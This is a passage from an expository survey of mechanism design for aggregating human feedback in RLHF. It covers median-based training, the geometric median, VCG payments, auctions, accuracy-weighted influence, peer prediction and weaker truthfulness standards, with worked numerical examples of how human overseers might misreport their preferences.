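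### Estimates, medians and the cautious choice

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an overseer's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps.

1. The developer computes an MLE for each overseer from that person's T comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, the developer draws a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the overseer was labeling by. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested well and wide in directions they hardly tested.
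3. The developer considers every way of picking one list of weights from each overseer's set, and takes the coordinate-wise median of each selection. This gives a whole set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, the developer finds the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians, then trains the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic part. Researchers who train models on a fixed dataset often choose policies this way, because otherwise a policy can look excellent merely for lack of data that would show its faults.

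With unlimited data, each confidence set shrinks to a point and there is only one median. The following example has three overseers and three features.

| | Detail | Bluntness | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Overseer 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Overseer 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The developer then trains a policy to maximize 0.3 × detail + 0.4 × bluntness − 0.3 × humor. The resulting policy depends on which combinations of features the model can produce.

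### A majority vote on each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the reachable points z(π) form a "hyperrectangle", a box in d dimensions. For example, if each feature's average can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the model must be able to reach every combination of averages in that range.

In a box, the best policy can set each feature separately, to its highest level if the median weight is positive and to its lowest level if the median weight is negative. With an odd number of overseers and no weights of exactly zero, the median is positive when more than half of the weights are. So with exact rewards, the method is a majority vote on whether each feature should be at its highest or lowest level. In the example, the policy is as detailed and blunt as possible, with as little humor as possible.

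The method is truthful for the same reason as voting by committees, with features in place of outputs. If overseer 1 reports a weight of −50 on bluntness instead of −0.2, the median is still 0.4. The method also prevents the earlier attack in which one overseer claimed to care intensely about numbered lists. The other four have a weight of zero on that feature, so its median stays at zero.

When the available feature vectors don't form a box, the size of the weights matters again, and an overseer may gain by exaggerating. In the earlier manipulation example, answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0). No answer has the higher level of both features, (3/4, 1/2). Three overseers have the following weights.

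| | Weights | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Overseer 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Overseer 3 | (2, 0.8) | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Median if all are honest | (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Median if overseer 1 reports (2, 0.4) | (2, 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.50 |

When the overseers report honestly, the method selects a. If overseer 1 doubles their reported weight on the first feature, the median weight on that feature rises from 1 to 2, and the method selects b, which overseer 1 prefers.

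The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Although it concerns averages over all prompts, a combination missing on one prompt can't be made up on another, because a policy reaches the highest possible average of a feature only if it gives an answer with the highest available level on every prompt. To reach the corner of the box where detail is highest and humor lowest, it therefore needs an answer on every prompt that has both the most detail and the least humor available there. If ten features can all vary on a prompt, the assumption requires answers at 1,024 different corners for that prompt. A language model can write far more than 1,024 answers, but some combinations may be impossible, such as the most warnings with the fewest words.

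The analysis leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, a larger median weight would push a feature further, so the weight's size would matter as well as its sign. An overseer who wants as much detail as possible and doesn't care about drift would then gain by exaggerating whenever their own weight is the median.

### How much an overseer can gain

In practice, the method is only approximately strategyproof because developers have to estimate the weights. Suppose an overseer has a weight of 0.1 on humor and compares 100 pairs of answers that differ only by one unit of humor. They choose the funnier answer about 52.5 percent of the time. In about 27 percent of such datasets, they will choose it fewer than 50 times, so their estimated weight will be negative. This almost never happens if they label as though their weight were 1. The exaggeration helps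 them if their vote decides the result for humor.

Pessimism adds to this. If the possible medians for a feature range from below zero to above it, the cautious choice is to set the feature to zero, where the uncertainty can't cause a loss. An overseer who exaggerates can move the whole range above zero, which raises the feature to its maximum.

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain. For any chosen failure probability η, with probability at least 1 − η, overseer i can gain no more than

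c · κᵢ · √((d + ln(n/η)) / T)

by misreporting, whatever the others do. Each term has a plain meaning.

- T is the number of comparisons per overseer. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.
- d is the number of features. More features mean more weights to estimate from the same labels.
- ln(n/η) is the price of requiring all n confidence sets to be right at once. It grows slowly.
- c doesn't depend on T or n, but it does depend on how large rewards can be. The proof contains a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest possible reward. This is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5, because an overseer who almost always picks the same answer reveals little about how much they prefer it.
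- κᵢ measures how badly the overseer's comparisons cover the policies the developer might train.

The formula for κᵢ uses the differences in features between the two answers in each comparison. Write x for one such list of differences and Σᵢ for the average of xxᵀ over the overseer's comparisons, a table showing how much the data vary in each direction. Then

κᵢ = max over π of √(z(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z(π)).

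Suppose there are two features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and every pair of answers differs by one unit in just one of them. If half the comparisons test each feature, κᵢ is √(2 + 2) = 2. If 99 percent test the first and 1 percent test the second, κᵢ is about 10, and the developer needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons for the same bound. If no comparison tests the second feature, there is no guarantee.

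Ordinary guarantees for training on fixed data only require the data to cover the best policy, since the developer just needs to recognize it. Strategyproofness requires broader coverage because it must hold for all possible reports, and the policy that overseer i can produce depends on what the others report. The developer therefore needs good estimates for every policy that some combination of reports could produce. If honesty only has to be best when the others are also honest, it is enough for the data to cover the policy that honest reports produce. Overseers can't change κᵢ, because it depends on which answers they see, not on how they label them.

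In practice, the bound requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten features and 100 overseers, rewards are no larger than 1, the failure probability is 5 percent, and the two answers in each comparison sit at opposite extremes of every feature, in varied combinations. Even if the factor of about 5 is the only constant in c, the formula guarantees a gain below 0.1 only after more than 100,000 comparisons per overseer. Actual gains may be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, but the March 2025 preprint has no experiments that test this.

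The remaining lies are fairly harmless. Reporting the wrong sign for a feature can only hurt an overseer, so overseers should at most exaggerate in the direction they really favor. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare guarantee still holds if overseers do this. But the labels would misrepresent how strongly people feel, so a developer shouldn't reuse them to measure that.

### The welfare guarantee and skewed preferences

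The second guarantee concerns social welfare. If π* is the policy with the highest welfare and π̂ is the one the method trains, then with high probability

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ c √(d ln(n/η) / n) + c · n · κ* · √((d + ln(n/η)) / T).

Here κ* is like κᵢ, except that it measures coverage of only the best policy, for the overseer whose data cover it worst. The constants c may differ from the earlier one.

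The first term is supposed to be the welfare loss from using the median weights when welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The second is the loss from having to estimate the weights, and it grows with the panel. To keep the second term from growing when the panel goes from 10 to 100 overseers, each overseer must label about 100 times as many comparisons, or about 1,000 times as many in total. I suspect the factor of n in the second term comes from the proof and not from the method. The proof replaces the overseers' true weights with estimates one person at a time and adds up the n possible changes in the median. But the median can't move further than the largest individual error, however many overseers there are.

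Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from this bound that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of overseers and comparisons grow, but this is wrong for skewed preferences. If it were right, the 1/n bound would not apply to the method. The box assumption does rule out the example behind that bound, in which raising one answer's feature means lowering another's.

Suppose 60 percent of overseers have a weight of 0.1 on some feature, such as graphic detail in answers about accidents, and 40 percent have a weight of −1. The feature ranges from −1 to 1.

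| | Median weight 0.1: highest level | Mean weight −0.34: lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 60 percent | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Utility for the 40 percent | −1 | 1 |
| Average utility | −0.34 | 0.34 |

The median method chooses the highest level, and average utility is 0.68 below the best possible. More comparisons don't reduce this gap, because it exists even when the developer knows everyone's weights. More overseers make the mistake more likely. The majority favors the feature 68 percent of the time in a panel of 5 drawn at random from this population, and about 98 percent of the time in a panel of 101.

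The error is in the lemma that the median and mean of the overseers' weights converge as the panel grows. The lemma assumes only that the weights are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme values are rare. Any bounded distribution qualifies, including the one in the example. The proof bounds the chance that at least half the weights exceed the population mean by some margin, on the grounds that few individual weights should be that far out. In the example, 60 percent of the weights are 0.44 above the mean.

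The lemma would hold with an extra assumption, for instance that each weight's distribution is symmetric, so that its mean and median coincide. The preprint does not assume this. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the convergence claim in the NeurIPS abstract and mention only conditions on policy coverage. With exact rewards and a box, it would be enough to assume that, for every feature, the mean weight has the same sign as the majority of weights. Each feature for which the signs differ adds twice the size of its mean weight to the loss.

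This kind of loss occurs because the method ignores how strongly people feel, but a method that responded to the strength of reports would give the 60 percent a reason to claim weights of 1. A developer who already knows that opponents care ten times as much as supporters can do better by raising the feature only if more than about 91 percent of overseers have a positive weight on it. This quota rule is as truthful as majority voting, provided the developer sets the quota before seeing the reports. A quota that depended on the reports would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

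The median isn't always the best truthful estimator of a mean, either. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) study people who each want the estimate to be as close as possible to their own value. They show that for symmetric distributions some truthful estimators have lower average squared error than the sample median, and they characterize the truthful estimators that are best in the worst case. Their participants have single-peaked preferences, however, while an overseer in this model always wants a feature at one extreme.

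It isn't clear how often real preferences are skewed enough to matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. They did not test the median method, but they did test random dictatorship, which also ignores how strongly people feel. It lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because a small group with strong feelings rarely faced a large majority with weak ones.

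### The geometric median

The coordinate-wise median handles each feature separately. The geometric median instead combines whole lists of weights by choosing the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's reports. The two are the same when there is only one feature. With several features, each overseer in effect pulls the result toward their own report with the same force, however far away it is, and the geometric median is the point where these pulls cancel out. It doesn't depend on which axes the developer chose, and engineers often use it to protect shared training against malicious participants.

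*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies participants who each want the result to be as close as possible to their own target. A single participant can move an average anywhere by reporting a sufficiently extreme point. Even a group can't do this to the geometric median if it is a minority, but the geometric median is not strategyproof, which means a participant can sometimes bring the result closer to their target by misreporting it.

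For example, say overseer 1 has a target of (0, 1), overseer 2 reports (0, −1), and overseer 3 reports a point very far to the right. If overseer 1 reports truthfully, the three pulls cancel only when they are 120° apart, which puts the geometric median at about (0.58, 0), a distance of 1.15 from overseer 1's target. If overseer 1 instead reports (0, 2), the geometric median moves to about (0.87, 0.5), and the distance falls to 1. The coordinate-wise median with truthful reports would be about (0, 0), also at a distance of 1, and overseer 1 couldn't improve on it by lying.

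In this case the lie reduces the distance by a factor of about 1.15. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in general, this factor can be arbitrarily large. The worst cases arise when the other reports fall almost along a line, as they might if people disagree sharply about one feature and only mildly about the rest. An overseer then does best to report a point closer to that line than their true target. If everyone does this, the reports move even closer to the line and the incentive to misreport grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which people end up ignoring every feature except the most divisive one.

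They also show a more favorable result for many other participants whose reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With high probability, the gain from misreporting then stays below a factor that depends on that distribution. Very large gains also require the target to be in a precise location. The developer can lower the factor by rescaling the features before taking the median, so that pulls along polarized features count for less.

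These results don't transfer directly to RLHF, where overseers care about the trained policy rather than the distance between lists of weights. In the box model, only the signs of the combined weights matter. An overseer whose side is certain to win on detail could report no preference on it and put their whole pull into bluntness. The coordinate-wise median is therefore safer for the box model, although neither median avoids the loss from skewed preferences when there is only one feature.

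### When pooled training is truthful

A more recent analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues is surprisingly favorable to ordinary RLHF. They consider a model that chooses between two answers to each query and faces the same mix of queries in use as in training. They prove that pooled training then gives each person the same expected utility as a lottery that, for each query, randomly draws one of the overseers who labeled it and answers as that person would label it.

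If overseers always choose the answer they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof. If every query also has the same mix of overseers, it is a random dictatorship. In the earlier examples, overseers manipulated the Borda count when it was used to pick a winner from three or more answers. Here each query has only two answers, and the model's chance of giving an answer follows the share of labels favoring that answer.

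Noise in the labels restores the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five overseers label a query whose features no other query shares. One of them prefers the first answer by a reward gap of 0.1, so their honest labels favor it 52.5 percent of the time. If that overseer chooses it every time instead, the chance that the model gives it rises by 9.5 percentage points. The same exaggeration still benefits overseers under the median method. A developer could reduce it by asking overseers which answer they prefer on reflection and counting one vote each, which removes the benefit of choosing the same answer every time.

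Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a developer who knows each overseer's preferences doesn't need to draw a new dictator for every query. A single model with fixed weights that randomizes its answers in the right proportions can give each overseer the same expected utility as those draws would, or come as close as the developer likes. This works because they assume that utility depends only on average features. The result would be less convincing for a user who asks one important question and gets the answer that a small minority prefers.

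*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up full strategyproofness for a method meant to reflect the size of each group in the population. It assumes that a group cares only about the probability that the policy gives its favorite answer. Every group then does best to name its true favorite, whatever the others do, but it may still gain by misreporting how it ranks the other answers. The paper bounds this gain when all groups misreport strategically. The assumption suits groups with one overriding demand, but not the five overseers in the immigration example, who would all prefer the balanced answer to a one-in-five chance of their own favorite.

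## Payments, earned influence and costs as incentives for truthful reports

Under every rule described so far, an overseer's report affects the overseer only through the output, set or policy that results. A developer can add other consequences, such as payments, influence over later decisions, or work the overseer has to do. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then no longer applies directly, because it assumes that overseers may rank the possible results in any order. If each result is an output together with a bill, nobody prefers a larger bill for the same output, which rules out many rankings.

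### Paying for the loss a report causes

The best-known payment scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each overseer reports what every output is worth to them in money, and the developer selects the output with the highest total. Each overseer then pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, state the charge as

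cᵢ = max over x of Σ_{j≠i} bⱼ(x) − Σ_{j≠i} bⱼ(x*),

where bⱼ(x) is the value that overseer j reports for output x, and x* is the selected output. The first term is the most the others could have had without overseer i, and the second is what they actually get.

Suppose three overseers value two outputs as follows, in dollars.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
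| Overseer 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 5 |

B wins. Without overseer 3, A would have won and been worth $5 to the other two combined, so overseer 3 pays $5 and comes out $2 ahead. Claiming that B is worth $100 would change neither the output nor the charge. Claiming less than $5 would make A win, and overseer 3 would miss out on the $2 gain. To make A win, overseer 1 would have to claim more than $5 for it. They would then pay $5 for an output worth $3 to them, because the others would lose $7 by not getting B and gain only $2 from A.

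An overseer's true value for the selected output, minus their charge, equals that true value plus the others' reported values for the output, minus an amount the overseer can't affect. The overseer therefore wants the developer to pick the output with the highest sum of their own true value and the others' reported values, and the developer does so if the overseer reports honestly.

A majority vote would have ignored how strongly people feel, as the median training method does, and would have selected A. The VCG rule takes strength of feeling into account without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

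### Budgets, wealth and collusion

Overseer 3's $5 has to go to someone whose report doesn't affect the charge, such as the developer. If the other two overseers shared it equally, overseer 1 could gain by reporting $4 for A instead of $3. B would still win, but the charge would rise to $6 and overseer 1 would receive $3 instead of $2.50.

Annotators expect to earn money, so few would agree to be charged. A developer could pay everyone a fixed fee and subtract the charges. This leaves the incentives unchanged because the fee doesn't depend on anyone's report. With a fee of $10 each, the choice between A and B would cost the developer $25. The fee has to cover the largest possible charge, which could be high if some overseers care a great deal about the outcome.

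Reports in dollars also favor the rich. Overseer 3 may offer $7 for B because $7 means little to them, while the $3 and $2 from the others represent strong feelings. The rule would then select the output that does less good. An honest report could also leave an overseer with a charge they can't pay, such as $5 for someone who values B at $7 but has only $4 to spend.

Collusion is easy in this example. If overseers 1 and 2 agree to claim $8 each for A, it wins by 16 to 7. Neither pays anything, because A would still have beaten B by 8 to 7 without either one's claim. Together they gain $5, and overseer 3 loses the $2 that overseer 3 would have gained if everyone had reported truthfully. The median rule for single-peaked preferences doesn't have this problem.

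### Payments in fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one shared model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. Training maximizes the total value to all members, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

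They prove that without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. A group that likes some answers more than others but gives even the worst one some value can gain by reporting a lower value for the worst answer, whatever the other groups do. To remove this incentive, they use a VCG charge that counts the drift penalty as part of the loss the group causes everyone else. For the usual drift penalty, any other truthful payment rule can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The developer can therefore adjust a fixed fee but can't find a cheaper incentive.

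To calculate a group's charge, the developer has to know which model it would have trained without that group, so n groups require n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees truthfulness. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness but may make a charge negative, meaning the developer owes the group money.

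Errors in the reported rewards weaken the guarantee only a little. If the rewards used in training are within ε of those reported, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards. With an error of 0.01, for example, a group of five can gain at most 0.1.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, with one simulated group that cared about harmlessness and another that cared about humor. A second test set the quality of summaries against their faithfulness. In both, a group could overstate its size or exaggerate its disagreement with the other group. Each lie produced a model the group liked better, but it raised the group's charge by more than the group gained, so honesty was best in every case. The simulations covered only these two kinds of lie and a limited set of blended models. The payment formula also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values,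 so it can't be used with MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that a single overseer can manipulate.

Park and colleagues apply payments to individual overseers who report probabilities. In their example, one overseer gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2. The developer takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales these to add up to 1, which gives A a probability of one third. If the first overseer reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, A gets 0.6.

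One remedy is to choose the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and to charge each overseer for the extra distance they impose on the others. With squared distance, the chosen probabilities are the mean of the reports. If one overseer truthfully reports 0.6 and two others report 0.2, the result is about 0.33. The first overseer pays about 0.036, which is the total squared distance between that result and the other two reports, because that distance would be zero without the first overseer's report.

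| First overseer's report | Result | Own loss from distance | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to the overseer's belief, but the charge outweighs the benefit. To set the charge, the developer must know how much money a closer result is worth to the overseer. If an overseer cares ten times as much about distance as the developer assumes, the charge is too small and the overseer does best to report 1. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such charges through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust what they pay each person. Their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts test reward models but not the payments.

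### Selling influence over an answer

VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the developer finds the policy with the highest total value. Nobody can do that for a language model, and with an imperfect search, a false report might lead to a result the liar prefers. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply.

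The company generates a set of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much each one is worth to them. The company then draws one reply at random, favoring candidates with a high total reported value and those its ordinary model would be likely to write. Advertisers pay according to how much their reports shift the probabilities. Because the payments are calculated for this random draw and don't assume that the company has found the best possible reply, advertisers do best by reporting honestly, however few candidates there are.

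Suppose there are two candidates, each with a probability of one half if one advertiser stays out. The first is worth 2 to that advertiser and the second is worth nothing. With the auction's main setting, τ, at 1, an honest report multiplies the first candidate's weight by e², raising its probability to 0.88. The advertiser's expected value is then 1.76 and the expected payment is 0.33, for a gain of 1.43. If the advertiser claims 4 instead of 2, the probability rises to 0.98, but the payment rises to 0.60 and the gain falls to 1.36.

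Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction on 50 made-up questions with two advertisers each. When the model writing the candidate replies had a short description of each advertiser, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the best possible result, using about as much computation as five ordinary replies. The researchers suggest the method wherever charging money is reasonable.

Participation is harder to guarantee than in an ordinary auction, where a bidder who doesn't take part loses nothing. An advertiser who stays out may still suffer from a reply that recommends a rival. Soumalias and colleagues show that no version of their auction can guarantee that everyone gains by taking part while also keeping its other guarantees. An advertiser can still expect not to lose if it assigns no candidate reply a negative value. That condition fails for an overseer who thinks an answer is dangerous,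 and who can't escape the model's effects on the world by declining to vote.

### Influence earned by accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward honesty with influence instead of money. Training proceeds in rounds. In each one, overseers report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of the reports. It later learns which answer really was better and lowers each overseer's weight according to their error:

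new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − truth)²),

where the truth is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number. When a round contains several comparisons, the rule uses the average squared error.

An overseer who wants as much weight as possible should report what they believe. Someone who thinks the first answer has a 60 percent chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.40 if they report 1. Many other ways of rewarding accuracy lack this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets the weight at 1 for an absolute error of up to 0.2, at 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and at 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same overseer expects a weight of 0.3 if they report honestly and 0.6 if they report 0.8 or more.

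The second guarantee limits how much worse the average can be than the best single overseer. With n overseers and T comparisons, one per round, its total squared error is at most 3√(T ln(n)/2) higher than that overseer's, if the developer sets α correctly. For five overseers, this limit is about 0.12 per comparison after 500 comparisons and 0.012 after 50,000. A simple average has no such guarantee, because it never gives more weight to overseers who have been more accurate.

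The proof of truthfulness covers an overseer's weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also changes when others make mistakes. An honest report therefore does not always maximize their expected share. For example, suppose an overseer has a tenth of the weight of their only rival, thinks both answers are equally likely to be better, and knows the rival will report 1. With α at 0.05, they do best by reporting about 0.49 instead of 0.50, a small distortion.

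Hao and Duan (2024) also state that the median is not truthful. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that each person wants a result close to their favorite. In Hao and Duan's model, each overseer instead wants the developer to choose that overseer's own report.

The later paper adds a version for when the developer can ask only one overseer per round, and it allows for mistakes in checking the truth. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, an overseer's best report differs from their belief by at most ε. In a simulation with five overseers, the most accurate one had more than 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the developer asked only one overseer per round, the most accurate overseer had nearly 80 percent after 2,500 rounds.

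### What counts as accurate

This rule requires a truth to compare reports with. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper uses questions that sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was busy. Their 2024 paper is about preferences between summaries, and it treats whichever summary customers turn out to prefer as the truth. That paper's experiment used real Reddit posts, but the overseers' preferences and the customers' verdicts were randomly generated.

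If overseers differ in values, accuracy in this sense means predicting what customers like. Suppose 60 percent of customers prefer blunt answers, and each check records the preference of one random customer. An overseer who predicts 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. Another overseer, who prefers gentle answers and honestly reports a 0.1 preference for blunt ones, has an average squared error of 0.49. After 500 comparisons with α at 0.05, the second overseer has roughly a thousandth of the first one's weight, despite reporting their own preference correctly.

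Hao and Duan avoid this by assuming that overseers treat their own preference as the probability that customers will agree. People who know their tastes are unusual don't fit that assumption. They would keep their influence by predicting the majority's choice, so the developer would get a good forecast of customer satisfaction but no record of the disagreement. Someone would still have to decide whose satisfaction counts.

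Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that overseers care about the final policy. An overseer who values weight only as a way to influence the model will eventually want to use it. They could answer many checkable questions honestly, build up a large weight, and then misreport on the one political question they care about. A loss of weight no longer matters in the last round.

### Rewards for effort and agreement

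Many judgments of AI outputs can't be checked against a later event. Peer prediction instead pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* describes the simplest version, in which two people each receive 1 if their reports agree and lose 1 if they don't.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) also explains that this rewards effort because someone who hasn't looked at the question can only guess what the other person saw, so they earn nothing on average.

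If overseers are paid for agreeing with each other, they can all earn the maximum without reading anything by always choosing the first answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) addresses this by subtracting the agreement between two overseers' answers to different comparisons. Suppose the first answer is better half the time and careful overseers spot the better one 80 percent of the time. Two of them agree on the same comparison 68 percent of the time and on different comparisons 50 percent of the time, so they earn 0.18 on average. Overseers who always choose the first answer agree all the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

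*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a guarantee called informed truthfulness. Honesty is an equilibrium, and it pays more than any equilibrium in which people's answers don't depend on their real views. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is best only if others are honest too.

Agreement payments also work poorly when people know their values are unusual. Under the simplest version, if 60 percent of overseers prefer the blunt answer, someone who prefers the gentle one loses 0.2 on average by saying so and earns 0.2 on average by claiming to prefer the blunt one.

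Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan's *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025) adapts these ideas to RLHF. It uses a principal-agent model, in which one party hires another whose effort it can't observe directly. Annotators choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly. The paper defines three goals for a payment scheme, which are to rule out equilibria of uninformed answers, make honesty an equilibrium and encourage effort. It proposes Acyclic Peer Agreement, a scheme that the researchers hope to prove can meet all three.

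*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models annotators' effort. An annotator either considers a comparison carefully or guesses at random, and the company pays according to a sample of checked work. Comparing annotators with an expert is unreliable when people may legitimately disagree, so the company can instead check whether each annotator gives the same answer when a question is repeated. An annotator who would choose the same answer nine times in ten gives matching answers 82 percent of the time, while one who guesses does so half the time.

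They compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it observed quality perfectly. With four times as many checks, the shortfall under steadily rising pay falls to about a quarter, while under the bonus it falls only to a little less than half. No other contract improves faster than steadily rising pay.

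None of this deters a careful overseer with an agenda, who will pass a consistency check easily and may earn the full bonus.

### Payments for accuracy when overseers have a stake

Larger payments for accuracy don't fully solve this problem, even when the truth eventually comes out. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study experts who report the probability of an event and also care about the decision based on their reports. Their example is a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of extreme weather before spending money on flood barriers. Some of the scientists have ties to construction companies.

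Without such ties, the city could use a proper scoring rule, which pays experts for accuracy in a way that maximizes their expected payment when they report honestly. But a small lie costs them very little. Suppose an error of size e lowers an expert's expected payment by 100e² dollars, and exaggerating by e earns them 10e dollars by influencing the city's decision. They do best to exaggerate by 0.05, which earns $0.50 and costs $0.25. If the city makes the scoring payments ten times as large, they still do best to exaggerate by 0.005.

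Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme of this kind with a finite budget can prevent manipulation in general, unless the decision ignores the reports. If the decision rises in proportion to the average report, the worst-case distortion for small stakes is, apart from constants and logarithms, at least

(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

where γ is the total size of the experts' stakes, β is the budget, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average, and n is the number of experts. They also give a payment rule that nearly achieves this limit by concentrating the rewards where a report affects the decision most. Adding experts helps because each one then has less influence.

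Sudden changes in the decision are worse. If the decision jumps at a threshold, even a tiny stake can distort it by at least a sixteenth of the jump in the worst case, whatever the budget. A rule that releases an answer when its average safety score passes a cutoff has such a jump.

The VCG rule is consistent with this theorem because it has a different purpose. Overseers report what each output is worth to them, and the rule counts their stakes as part of the welfare it maximizes. The city wants to act on the experts' beliefs and disregard their stakes. A developer choosing a chatbot's tone may want to count overseers' stakes, but one asking experts whether an answer about drug doses is correct wants to use only their beliefs.

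Bribes are easier to counter than personal stakes. Suppose a city will spend between $30 million and $130 million, and a construction company that earns 5 percent of the spending offers experts a share of it. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a payment budget of $100 million would guarantee honesty from a single expert, while a total of $5 million would be enough for 20 experts and $1 million for 100. A large enough budget makes bribes unprofitable because the company has to pay the experts a share of all the spending, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. If the company could pay only for spending above that minimum, the guarantee would fail.

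### Demonstrations that cost something

Even without payments, people can lose by misreporting if they reveal their preferences through work that matters to them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers one robot that helps several people with different preferences. The people first work for themselves, which earns them something and shows the robot what they value. The robot then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

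The paper proves that if people get a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, each does best to work honestly, whatever the others do. This holds even though no one is a dictator and more than two outcomes are possible. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because a person's work affects their own payoff directly, as well as influencing the robot.

A simplified example shows what "large enough" involves. Suppose five people each spend eight hours on task A, B or C, and the robot then does whichever task the most people chose. C wins ties. Two people choose B and two choose C. The fifth values an hour of work on A at 10, on B at 9 and on C at 0, whoever does it. If the fifth person works on A, they earn 80 and the robot does C, which is worth nothing to them. If they work on B, they earn 72 and the robot does B.

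Lying loses the person 8 in total but gains them 9 for every hour the robot works, so honesty is best only if the robot works for less than about 53 minutes. If B were worth 9.9 an hour instead of 9, the limit would be under five minutes. People who are almost indifferent between two tasks lose very little by misrepresenting their preference.

Overseers who choose between two answers lose nothing by picking the one they think is worse. The theorem would better fit employees who write replies to their own customers, which a developer then uses to train a model, because writing in a style they think is worse could lose them sales. But the theorem also needs people's own work to supply a large share of the reward, and a model that goes on to answer millions of messages does far more of the work than the employees did.

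## Weaker standards of truthfulness

Strategyproofness requires that no overseer can ever gain by lying, which may be stricter than necessary. A developer might accept a rule under which lying helps in only one in a million profiles, or one under which nobody can find a helpful lie, or one under which finding it requires knowing everyone else's report. Researchers have defined a weaker standard for each of these cases. They have also proposed a standard stronger than strategyproofness, under which people can see for themselves that honesty is best.

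### How often a lie pays

Suppose three overseers choose among three outputs by plurality, and ties go to the output that comes first in the alphabet. If two of them share a favorite, it wins and nobody can gain by lying. If all three favorites differ, A wins the tie. An overseer with the ranking BCA can then gain by voting for C, and one with the ranking CBA can gain by voting for B. In 36 of the 216 possible profiles of rankings, all three favorites differ and at least one overseer has one of these two rankings. If all profiles are equally likely, the probability that somebody can gain by lying is therefore one in six.

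Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked whether a reasonable rule could bring such figures close to zero. Draw every overseer's true ranking at random, then draw a random report for overseer i, and let Mᵢ be the probability that i gains by submitting it. For three outputs, they prove that

M₁ + … + Mₙ ≥ C·ε⁶,

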